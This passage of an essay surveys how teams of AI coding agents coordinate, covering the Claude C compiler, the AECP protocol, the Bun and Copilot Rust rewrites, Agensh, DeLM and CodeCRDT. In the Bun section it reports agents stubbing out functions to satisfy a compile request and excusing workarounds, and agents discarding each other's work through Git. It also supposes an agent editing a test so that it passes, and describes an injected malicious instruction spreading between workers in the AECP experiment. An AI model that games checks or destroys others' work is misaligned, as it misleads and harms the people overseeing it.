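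Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was outside that selection. If it didn't, the agent could keep switching some of those files back to GCC and retesting until it had narrowed down the fault. Agents with different selections found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

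Even this left some faults behind, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together. The arithmetic shows why random selection is bad at finding them. Suppose that the agents' compiler handles a tenth of the files in each trial. A fault in one file turns up in a tenth of the trials, but a fault that needs two particular files turns up in only about

(1/10)² = 1/100

of them. Carlini had to add a separate search for such pairs. They resemble semantic conflicts between agents.

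Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini responded by testing each commit automatically and enforcing the results more strictly. Cursor had instead tolerated small errors, but strict checking is probably easier with 16 agents than with hundreds.

### What remained broken, and Lattner's review

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It also passed 99% of most compiler test suites. But Carlini lists several failures. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start on x86 processors, and the compiler's output for this code was over 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so it calls GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still faulty. Some projects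 didn't compile. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. One would expect this if the parts depended too closely on each other, although he didn't measure whether they did. He also used agents, not just tests, to improve the structure. He had one agent merge duplicate code and another criticise the design as an experienced Rust programmer would and restructure it. He judged the result reasonable but nowhere near an expert's work.

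Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, then reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes him as saying that the code resembled "a competent textbook implementation", such as a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. Lattner also found several design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests, where a human would have built a more general abstraction. He took this as a sign that current AI is good at assembling known techniques and meeting measurable goals, but weaker at the open-ended generalisation that production software needs.

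General abstractions make later features easier to add, but they rarely help a program pass its current tests. An agent that works from one failing test to the next therefore has little reason to build them. Lattner's criticism fits Carlini's trouble extending the compiler, though neither man proved the connection.

The compiler's textbook design may owe little to the specification. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* reports the complaint that the model had learned from the kind of code it was asked to reproduce. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training had already covered how people build compilers, and this filled many of the gaps in Carlini's short specification. Training would help less with a product that had an unusual design. Another critic pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding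 ways around the agents' difficulties, and Carlini's own account supports this.

### Recording promises so that a machine can check them

A test of two parts together can't run until both exist, and by then each agent may have built a lot on a wrong assumption. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to catch disagreements between agents earlier. Their Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol makes agents file structured records, called artifacts, instead of sending messages, and the harness acts on those records.

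Xue and colleagues first studied where teams that exchange ordinary messages waste effort. On 104 programming tasks, the teams used 26.8% of their tokens to explore things that had already come up, and another 22.2% for rework after agents made incompatible decisions at the boundaries between modules. These figures are estimates because a language model did the labelling. The protocol uses a different type of record to address each kind of waste.

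1. A leader agent turns the specification into a plan that lists the modules, their public functions and their dependencies. It then gives each module to one worker.
2. A worker that discovers something useful files a *Knowledge Artifact*. This contains a claim, the part of the code it applies to and, if the worker wishes, a short executable check called a witness. In the paper's example, the claim is that the function `getUserProfile` returns `None` for a user who doesn't exist. The harness runs the witness and rejects the record if the claim turns out to be false.
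3. When another worker opens that part of the code, the harness shows it the claim along with the code. The worker doesn't have to remember a message from an hour ago and realise that it now matters.
4. A worker that others depend on files a *Contract Artifact*, which states the name of each function or class, how to call it and what it returns. From this the harness creates a stub, a placeholder with the right name and inputs but no behaviour. Other workers can write code against the stub straight away, and the real module later takes its place.
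5. When the worker submits the module, the harness compares the code with the contract without running it. If a name, an input or the shape of a result provably differs, or part of the stub is still there, the harness rejects the submission. The worker must then repair the code or revise the contract.
6. If a contract changes, the harness looks up which workers have registered as users of the changed part and marks them as stale. A stale worker can't finish until it has read the new contract and registered again.

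In the shop, a contract for `set_price` would specify the function's name and inputs but wouldn't include the rule about the cache. Agent B's direct write to the database would pass the interface check, and the lamp would still cost 100. A Knowledge Artifact might prevent this. If Agent A attached the claim "every price change must clear the cache" to the price file, B would receive it on opening the file. But A would have to realise that the rule is worth recording before B finishes, and B would still have to follow it.

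The experiments used five models and three benchmarks in which agents build Python packages from written descriptions. All the teams had three workers, the same plan and the same division of modules. The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed. Those marked "about" are calculated from the relative gains that Xue and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Score | AECP's relative gain | Time AECP saved |
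|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% | 10.6% | not reported as an average |
| Team with free messages | about 41% | 28.2% | 16.5% |
| Isolated workers and a manager who merges | about 48% | 8.5% | 24.9% |
| AECP | 52.1% | | |

The comparison with the free-message team is the most informative, because the two teams differed only in how they communicated. Agents that exchanged free-form messages did worse than one agent alone, but replacing the messages with checked records made the team do better than the single agent. This is consistent with *CooperBench*, which found that agents often failed to do what they had promised their partners. The manager that merges the work follows the design of CAID, Geng and Neubig's system.

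AECP used 46% more tokens than the single agent. In one run that sorted the tasks by difficulty, the single agent did best on the easy ones and slightly better on the medium ones, while AECP led on the hard ones. Letting the leader choose the number of workers cut the average time by 18.6% without lowering the score, and it chose one worker for 39 of the 104 tasks.

With Claude Opus 4.6 on the largest benchmark, the harness found at least one broken contract in 54% of the tasks and had to warn workers about a revised contract in 62%. So writing an agreement down was often not enough to make agents keep it. The contracts reduced the team's token use by 13.2%, on top of a 25.5% reduction from an earlier step that introduced the Knowledge Artifacts. That earlier step also moved the workers into one shared folder, so the artifacts may not account for the whole 25.5%.

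In a separate experiment, one worker tried to spread a malicious change by falsely presenting it as a design requirement for compatibility with another module. When workers could message each other freely, the instruction reached other workers in 19 of 20 cases, and they carried it out in eight. Under AECP it never reached them, because there was no message channel. Xue and colleagues warn that they didn't test an attacker who hides the instruction in a record or in the code.

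All these scores count passed tests, and the study didn't examine the design of the finished packages. A contract makes both sides of an interface agree, but the agents may still have chosen a poor interface.

### Bun, with the old program as the specification

A working version of a program is usually its most complete specification. Engineer's Codex (2026) argues in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents, but cautions that agents miss an old system's hidden behaviour.

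Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun is the largest well-documented case of many agents working in parallel. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and tests and packages JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents working at once. Anthropic owns Bun and supplied an unreleased model for the work, so it had an interest in the outcome.

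Sumner made the two largest design decisions himself. He decided to rewrite the whole program at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. He also decided that the Rust should look like a direct translation of the Zig, with the same architecture, so that his team would still understand it.

He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the Zig code's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide called `PORTING.md`. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* remarks that the guide makes sense to a Rust expert. A harder question was when the program should release each piece of memory, which Rust requires the code to state and Zig leaves to the programmer. Agents traced every field of every data structure, proposed an answer for each, had two other agents challenge it, and recorded the result in a second file,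 `LIFETIMES.tsv`. Sumner read both files before the translation began.

Sumner came fairly close to the complete advance list of decisions that Yan thinks impossible, because most of the decisions were already made in the old program and the two files covered many of those that the change of language added. Other decisions came up during the work. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but many parts had circular dependencies. Agents worked out and recorded where the tangled code should go, and then other agents moved it.

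After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others checked it for faults against the original and the two guides, and a fourth applied the corrections. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the 64 agents. The last step was to run Bun's own tests, which make over a million checks. These tests are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version without being translated. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted. He puts the cost at around $165,000.

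The agents quickly exposed gaps in the written instructions. Agents that shared a folder ran Git commands that hid or threw away each other's unsaved work, until Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for all the packages to compile, agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stubs, which met the request as written but defeated its purpose. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He watched the work for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he corrected the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

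The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a check in Zig always runs the function call inside it, while the similar check in Rust is left out of the released version, along with the call. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, and a million checks missed the error. It cut the number of filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

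Nineteen is still a small number for a program of this size, and the first Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. But the Rust version inherited weaknesses from the old program. The storage fault also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the memory safety that Rust normally ensures. Sumner expects to reduce this share by gradually restructuring the program. The agents only had to reproduce Bun's existing design, so the project is weak evidence that files and tests can carry a new one.

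### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Engineer's Codex reports his estimate that it took around $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his time.

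GitHub took the opposite approach to Sumner's, replacing one component per pull request in the main version of the program and shipping 135 releases while the work went on. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests in about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine a week. Each new component had to work with the old ones around it, so a misunderstanding at an interface could surface before the agents built much on it. The change can also be partial. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its command-line tool now used the Rust software, with a terminal interface that was still in TypeScript.

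People made the main decisions here too. The team chose to leave TypeScript so that programs in six languages could embed the agent software. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that Toub's colleagues built the connections to those languages and reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines. The code averages about 6,000 lines per pull request, far more than most reviewers can read carefully. GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and "a team of agents" but didn't include how many ran at once. The rewrite is therefore better evidence for using an old program as a specification than for coordinating many agents.

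A reference program doesn't make the process automatic. Scott Chacon used agents to rewrite Git in Rust. He expected to write an instruction file, leave a group of agents running in loops and have everything done in a few days, but it didn't work that way.

### Instruction files and specification-first work

A new product has no old version to copy, so teams write down what they want. Many put a file such as `AGENTS.md` in the repository, and coding agents read it when they start. It typically explains how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow.

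OpenAI has described an internal product that three engineers started from an empty repository. Five months later, it had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Agents wrote even the first `AGENTS.md`. According to a summary by MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, the project's single giant instruction file had filled up with outdated rules that crowded out the task at hand. The team replaced it with a short guide that pointed agents to current plans and decisions. An outdated rule is worse than a missing one if agents follow it, and no test fails to alert the team when a written rule becomes outdated.

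The .NET team at Microsoft tried instructions on a much older program with millions of lines of code. According to a summary on daily.dev, Copilot's coding agent made 878 pull requests there over ten months, and its success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper setup instructions. This was a before-and-after comparison, so better models or a better choice of tasks may explain some of the rise. Setup instructions also tell an agent how to run the program, not what the program is for. The agent did best at cleaning up and removing code, with a success rate of 84.7%, and worst at improving performance, at 54.5%. The team also found that it struggled with architectural judgment.

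The AECP experiment gives firmer evidence because it held the plan, the tools and the division of work constant. Its main comparison was with free messages, so it doesn't measure instruction files directly, but it suggests a weakness in them. An agent reads an instruction file at the start and has to recall the right rule when it applies. AECP's harness instead supplies a finding when the agent opens the relevant code, and checks afterwards that interfaces match what the agents agreed.

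Specification-first workflows add more checks of this kind. The team agrees on a specification before any agent writes code, then tests the code against it. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an official Claude Code plugin that uses this approach to rewrite old programs. Claude first extracts the old program's behaviour as testable rules, each with a reference to the code it came from. After a person approves the plan, Claude writes the new version. The workflow then runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results.

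The plugin also plants faults in the program to check whether the tests catch them. This matters a great deal if the tests are to carry the design. Tests that catch 18 of 20 planted faults would probably catch about nine in ten real faults of the same sort, but they may do much worse on faults that nobody thought to plant.

A team that writes the specification first has to make decisions when it knows least about the problem. Cursor's agents, working from a vague specification, built features that few people use, and Parnas realized only in hindsight that he had specified too much. Anyone who relies on a specification therefore needs a way to revise it and a way to make the agents notice the revision, such as marking workers as stale.

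### What tests leave unstated

The main objection to this view is that tests describe what a program does, while much of the design intent concerns its structure, its priorities and the reasons for both. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that in an old system many constraints are outside the repository, in people's memories and in what other teams rely on. He warns that agents left unsupervised there may produce something that works but has the wrong design.

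A team can turn some structural decisions into tests. Suppose Agent A had added this to the shop's code:

```python
def test_only_one_place_writes_prices():
    code = open("prices.py").read()
    writes = code.count("database[item] =") + code.count("database.update(")
    assert writes == 1
```

The test passes in A's copy, where only `set_price` writes to the database. After the merge, it finds a second write, in B's `set_many_prices`, and fails. An ordinary test by A couldn't have caught the second write, because A could test only the functions in its own copy. A structural rule also covers functions that other agents haven't written yet. An agent could get around this crude version by renaming a variable, but better tools can enforce the same rule.

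However, an agent that sees the test fail and doesn't know about the cache could change the 1 to a 2, and every test would pass again. The agents that filled Bun with empty stubs made a similar repair. A comment about the cache would help, but then the design would again depend on an agent reading text and acting on it.

The reason for a design decision matters even when nobody breaks a rule. The shop has a cache because its database is slow. If the shop buys a faster database, the cache may no longer be worth the added complexity, but all its tests will still pass and agents will keep maintaining it. A decision record could state the reason for the cache, but somebody would have to think to check it when the database changed.

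Priorities are even harder to express in tests, because most tests either pass or fail, and a list of them doesn't show which ones the owner would give up first. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all its tests but still produced slow code. A team can add a test for speed, as Cursor did when it set time limits for its browser, but someone first has to notice that speed matters and decide how fast the product needs to be.

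It also matters who writes the tests. In the .NET project, 65.7% of the lines that the agent added were test code, and the team worried that such tests might treat incorrect behaviour as correct. An agent that misunderstands a task can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, and the test will then fail whenever a later agent fixes the code. Carlini and Sumner were largely protected from this because GCC and the compiler test suites existed before Carlini's agents started, and Bun's tests existed before Sumner's did.

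## The view that agents can organise themselves

Carlini's sixteen agents had good tests but no planner, and they chose their own tasks. Supporters of the fifth answer think much larger groups can work this way, with the agents together keeping the design intent in the code, their messages and a shared record of what each has found and is doing.

### Why a coordinator becomes a bottleneck

A coordinator makes agents wait. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed Claude Code on a task that involved building the processor, graphics and audio of a retro games console. The main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its helpers, and waiting made up 44% of all the agents' combined time. Four agents without a main agent spent 2% of their time waiting and finished in less than a fifth of the time. This was a single task, and the gap was much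 smaller on average.

A coordinator also slows the spread of information, because every finding has to pass through it. With a shared record, the other agents can read each finding, and any later correction, in its author's own words as soon as it appears.

Changes also don't all need central approval if agents soon find and repair each other's mistakes. Cursor relied on this after it removed its integrator. But Lin explains that its agents could trust others to fix an error because planners had given each part of the code to an agent who was responsible for it. A group without planners needs another way to ensure that someone makes the repair.

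The idea is older than language models. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) traces it to the "blackboard" systems of around 1980, in which specialised programs solved a problem by reading from and writing to a shared workspace. Another precursor is stigmergy, in which robots coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings, much as ants follow scent trails.

### How Agensh works

The largest test of this view comes from Microsoft Research. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that ran up to 1,024 agents on one program without a planner. All the agents get the same instructions, apart from their names, and repeat five steps.

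1. **Gather context.** The agent reads the goal, the current state of the work, its messages and the group's findings, and looks for something that still needs doing.
2. **Claim a subtask.** It announces what it will work on. If two claims overlap, the agents settle the matter by direct message.
3. **Take action.** It works on its own copy of the code and posts findings that might help others.
4. **Verify the results.** It checks the work against the subtask's requirements and revises it until it meets them.
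5. **Merge.** It adds the work to the main branch and posts a summary. If there is a conflict, it fetches the latest code, resolves the conflict and tries again.

The agents don't work in rounds, so a fast agent can go through the loop several times while a slow one finishes a single subtask.

The services that support the loop include a shared workspace, which is a Git repository with pull requests, and a message service. Messages in the common channel wait until an agent's next turn, while direct messages can arrive during the current turn. Because direct messages interrupt an agent's work, the instructions reserve them for urgent matters, such as two agents being about to edit the same thing.

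The third service, the shared context, is a log that agents can add to but not alter. It has five types of entry.

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| `CLAIM` | What an agent is working on |
| `OBSERVED` | Notable behaviour of the program the agents are copying |
| `FACT` | Something an agent has confirmed |
| `FAIL` | An idea that an agent has found to be wrong |
| `PATCH_SUMMARY` | A finished change, with its files, its main idea and the evidence that it works |

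According to the instructions, `FAIL` is the most valuable type because it stops other agents from spending time on the same mistake. New entries can reach the other agents in the middle of a turn, as direct messages can.

No type is specifically for design decisions or the reasons behind them. In the shop example, Agent A could post a `PATCH_SUMMARY` saying it had added a price cache and `set_price` clears old entries. Agent B would receive this while writing its bulk update and could work out that it had to clear the cache too. But summaries are limited to 300 characters and other entries to 100. Agent A could put the reason for the cache in a longer attached note, which B would see only if it opened it.

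Short entries are necessary because a log that everyone reads doesn't escape the growth in the number of pairs. If each of *n* agents posts one entry and every other agent receives it, the service makes

*n*(*n* − 1)

deliveries, or more than a million for 1,024 agents. An agent that reads the log gets at most the latest 2,000 entries, which is about two per agent at that size. It can search the older ones, but only if it suspects that they contain something relevant. An invariant posted in the first hour could therefore stay in the log while agents that start new subtasks later never see it.

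### What more agents achieved

Zhan and colleagues tested Agensh on ProgramBench, a benchmark from Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026). Agents get a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests then compare the new program's behaviour with the original's.

The five tasks were the hardest of the benchmark's 200, judged by earlier models' scores. They were the video and audio tool FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc, the PHP language and the code indexer ctags. Every group used the model GPT-5.6-sol and had six hours. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with 8, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. On pandoc, one agent passed 33.89%, 128 agents passed 50.94% and 1,024 agents passed 55.06%.

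Larger groups also made progress sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. A single agent did not reach 30% in the first two hours.

The six-hour limit applied to elapsed time, though, and not to total computing. Agensh started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. If every agent worked until the end, 128 agents used about 700 agent-hours and 1,024 used about 4,840, compared with six for the single agent. On pandoc, the 17-point gain from going from one agent to 128 took about 41 agent-hours per point, and the four-point gain from going to 1,024 took about 1,000 per point. These are rough estimates of the computing used, because agents may have been idle some of the time and Zhan and colleagues don't report token use.

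That may suit someone who needs the program quickly. It doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who compared teams and single agents on equal budgets. Zhan and colleagues also don't report repeat runs, tests of Agensh without the log or the messages, or a comparison with a team that has a coordinator. Their results show that a group without a planner can pass more tests when it has more agents, but not that it uses the extra agents better than a hierarchy would.

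### The roles that agents took on

The run records show how the agents divided the work of coordinating. Agents in a group of eight building gromacs announced an interface for the program's modules, then wrote separate modules that followed it. In another group of eight, working on FFmpeg, one agent found that its claim overlapped with another's, discussed it, and took on complementary work instead.

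With 32 agents, reviews began to involve several agents at once. Several agents approved a change to PHP before another found a case where it failed. The group withdrew its approval, the author fixed the fault, and the reviewers checked the change again before one of them merged it.

With 128 agents, agents that wrote changes started choosing reviewers who had worked on similar code and returning to them later. Two agents on pandoc agreed that the author of a change would update and test it, then send that exact version to a colleague to check and merge. Other agents copied this procedure. After some failures, agents changed it so that the colleague updated, tested and merged the change in one go. This probably helped because the main branch could otherwise change between the author's test and the merge.

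Several of the 1,024 agents in Agensh worked as specialist integrators. An agent that had written code could ask a few of them for help, accept the first suitable reply, cancel the other requests and hand over the code. Many agents could therefore do the integration work, whereas Cursor's single integrator had been a bottleneck.

Zhan and colleagues give these cases as examples and don't count how often they occurred, so it's unclear how much the roles contributed to the scores. The agents also organised themselves within limits that people had set. People wrote the five-step loop and staggered the start times to reduce overlapping claims. The harness prompted any agent idle for ten minutes to find more work. Forty-five minutes before the end, it sent all the agents an instruction to stop adding features and merge what they had. A planner would normally have given these instructions.

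### What the old program decided for them

Yang and colleagues compare running the original program in ProgramBench to asking a product manager what should happen when a user types a certain command. Every Agensh agent could run the original program without waiting for the others. When two agents disagreed about what the new program should do, they could check what the old one did. The agents therefore did have a central source for the product's purpose and outward behaviour.

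The agents had to design the program's internal structure themselves, since they couldn't read the original code as Sumner's agents could. But the score doesn't measure the quality of that design, because Yang and colleagues wrote the tests so that a program with any structure could pass. If two groups of agents had represented documents in incompatible ways inside pandoc, the program would have lost no points as long as its output was right. When Yang and colleagues ran their own experiments with single agents, the models tended to put the whole program into one file and write longer functions than people do. Zhan and colleagues didn't examine the finished code for duplication or tight coupling.

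The score is rough even as a measure of behaviour. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed isn't a reliable measure of how much of a program works, because one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

### DeLM, where each agent builds its own version

The idea for Agensh's shared log comes from DeLM, a system by Mao and colleagues. DeLM also has a task queue that any agent can add to. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. The queue shows who owns each task and whether that agent is still running. If the owner stops before finishing, an agent that needs the result can build it.

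Agents can attach files to their log entries. Another agent can look at the changes and copy the files into its own workspace, but DeLM blocks the copy if it would overwrite work it can't account for. In 80.3% of the 720 agent records that Mao and colleagues examined, the agent copied a file and later copied a revised version of it.

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, averaged over three runs.

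| Model | Arrangement | Tasks passed | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent | 71.7% | 26.9 | $9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 17.5 | $13.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 13.2 | $23.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | One agent | 81.7% | 130.8 | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DeLM, two agents | 93.3% | 64.8 | $17.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DeLM, four agents | 89.2% | 52.5 | $29.98 |

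Two agents did better than one with both models, and with Claude they also cost less. Four agents were faster still but less accurate than two. Mao and colleagues explain that with four, each agent wrote less of its own solution and took more from the others, so parts were more likely to fit badly and a single fault was more likely to spread. With so few tasks and runs, a drop of three or four points could also be due to chance.

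DeLM was also tested with parts removed. Hiding which agent was doing what made two agents slower than one. Two agents were also slightly slower than one when they could share results only after finishing a task, and about as fast as one when direct messages replaced the log. None of these changes lowered accuracy by more than about three points, far less than DeLM's lead over a single agent. The shared records therefore explain the gain in speed better than the gain in accuracy. A second agent may improve accuracy in other ways, for example by checking the same work.

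In DeLM, each agent submits its own complete solution, so the agents never have to agree on a single program, which is one of the hardest parts of building a product together. A company would have to choose one of the solutions, and would probably want its agents to start the next task from the same version.

On pandoc, four DeLM agents running Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.00% of the tests in two hours, nearly as many as 128 Agensh agents passed in six. This shows that a small group can reach a similar score, but because the models and harnesses were different, it doesn't show that DeLM organises agents better.

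### CodeCRDT, where everyone edits one document

Agents in CodeCRDT write code in a shared live document, as people do in an online word processor, and usually see each other's changes within a fraction of a second. The document uses conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), data structures that combine simultaneous edits by fixed rules so that every copy ends up the same.

An agent called the outliner first writes a skeleton of the program with a list of gaps to fill. To claim a gap, another agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks again. If two agents have claimed the same gap, only one keeps it under the rules, and the other moves on. The agents don't message each other, but they aren't entirely self-organised, because the outliner decides what the parts will be.

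Pugachev ran 600 trials on six small web applications, such as a noughts-and-crosses game and a timer. In half of the trials the agents worked in parallel, with at most five at once, and in the other half they worked one after another. Parallel work was 21.1% faster on the best task and 39.4% slower on the worst. On three of the tasks, the parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more code. A language model graded the parallel code 7.7% lower for quality and 25% higher for performance.

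Every edit merged, but the rules guarantee this whether or not the combined code makes sense. Pugachev inspected 60 of the trials by hand and estimated that 5 to 10% had semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or data of the wrong type. He also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 or 10%. The trials show that semantic conflicts still occur when agents can see each other's edits almost immediately, but they don't give a reliable rate.

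### Why Cursor's equal agents failed

Cursor's group of equal agents also shared a record, so if these systems worked, its failure needs explaining. The lock on its coordination file is the simplest explanation. Agensh lets agents post overlapping claims and sort them out afterwards, while DeLM and CodeCRDT settle each claim automatically, so agents in all three systems don't have to remember to release a lock. The lock would explain why Cursor's agents waited, but not why they still avoided difficult tasks after Cursor removed it.

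Cursor's file also held less information. It showed which tasks agents had taken, whereas Agensh and DeLM also record findings and failed attempts. DeLM's results suggest that such records save a lot of time. Another experiment suggests that finished work is the most useful thing to share. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared ways of coordinating agents on written tasks such as planning a security upgrade. Agents that saw what earlier agents had produced scored highest, at 0.724 out of 1. Teams with a coordinator scored 0.640, and agents that announced their intentions beforehand scored 0.510. However, the highest-scoring agents worked one at a time, so they lost the speed of parallel work, and a language model did the scoring.

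The models have also changed since late 2025. Lin noticed at the time that GPT-5.2 stayed focused on long jobs better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, using a forum and a shared repository. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while often working on files that other agents had written.

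Newer models don't solve every problem with equal agents. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch the same name. Copies of one model can all choose the same task and approach it in the same way. Agensh's staggered starts reduce this risk, because most agents see other claims in the log when they start.

The task probably mattered at least as much as the model. Cursor's agents had to decide which parts of a browser were worth building, and they had no reference program to check their work against. In ProgramBench, an agent can run the old program and the new one on the same input, find a difference and repair it. Many small, safe repairs will raise the score, so Agensh's agents could have passed more tests even if they avoided difficult work as Cursor's did. Nobody has yet tested the four explanations separately, for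 example by running Cursor's old design with a current model.

### When nobody has settled the goal

A shared record helps less when agents start with different goals. Mediratta and colleagues tested this with pairs of requests for the same code. In complementary pairs, the two changes had to share an interface. In contradictory pairs, the obvious changes conflicted, but a single solution could satisfy both requests. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

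| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A coordinator with both requests and two helpers | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two parallel agents with a shared message file | 20–22% | 63–71% |
| Two parallel agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The coordinator did almost as well as the single agent on the contradictory requests, while parallel agents with a message file did little better than agents that didn't know about each other. This is the best evidence against replacing a central holder with messages. It is weaker evidence against Agensh's full loop, because the experiment merged the two changes only after both agents had stopped, so neither could repair the result. The agents that took turns exchanged no messages but could see finished code, and they did far better than the parallel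 agents.

The fantasy games suggest that a leader isn't enough either. Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of instructions made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. They ran at speeds that didn't suit human players, had baffling screens, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concludes that the models have "poor taste" in this area and need a lot of human direction.

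## The view that people must hold the design

Supporters of the sixth answer think every product needs human direction, not just Anthropic's fantasy games. A product exists to serve somebody's purposes, so people must decide what it is for and whether the result is good enough. Hardly anyone disputes that, but supporters also make the more demanding claim that people must understand how the program works and why it works that way.

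One reason for this view is responsibility. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who blogs about agents, argues that if machines can't be accountable, people need to be able to understand what the machines produce. He imagines agents turning customers' support tickets straight into changes and other agents reviewing those changes, leaving people to "rubber stamp in the morning". The other reason is much older and concerns the limits of what a program's documents can contain.

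### What Naur thought documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a job well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

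Naur thought such a programmer knows more than any document contains. They can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way. They can also see which existing part of the program a requested change resembles. Naur believed that nobody could write rules for seeing such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or a tune.

His main example is a compiler that group A had written for a particular language and computer. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from A's. Group A supplied the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. B's programmers sent A their proposals for adding the new features. In several major cases, B's programmers had overlooked facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed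 at length, and had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

Other programmers later took over B's compiler without help from A. About ten years after that, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

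Naur explained this decay by pointing out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all look correct from outside. For example, an agent could correct the shop's stale lamp price by sending the bulk update through `set_price`, by having the bulk update clear the cache itself, or by removing the cache. The lamp would cost 80 in every case. But only someone who knows what the cache is for would see that removing it would make the shop slow again, and that clearing it in a second place would give later agents another rule to remember.

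In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes. It dies when that team disperses, even if it still runs and produces useful results. Its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can take over a living program by working closely with people who know it, much as a student learns an instrument. Naur held that recovering the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible". A new team could form its own theory of the old code, but this would be costly and the theory might not match the code. He thought the team should usually discard the program and solve the problem from scratch.

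All this rests on Naur's own experience and what colleagues told him. Group A may have had better designers than group B, and he had no comparison that could rule this out.

### Whether an agent can rebuild the theory

Agents often start in the position of programmers who have inherited a dead program, as they did in every new session on Carlini's compiler. Programmers now disagree about whether rereading the code is enough.

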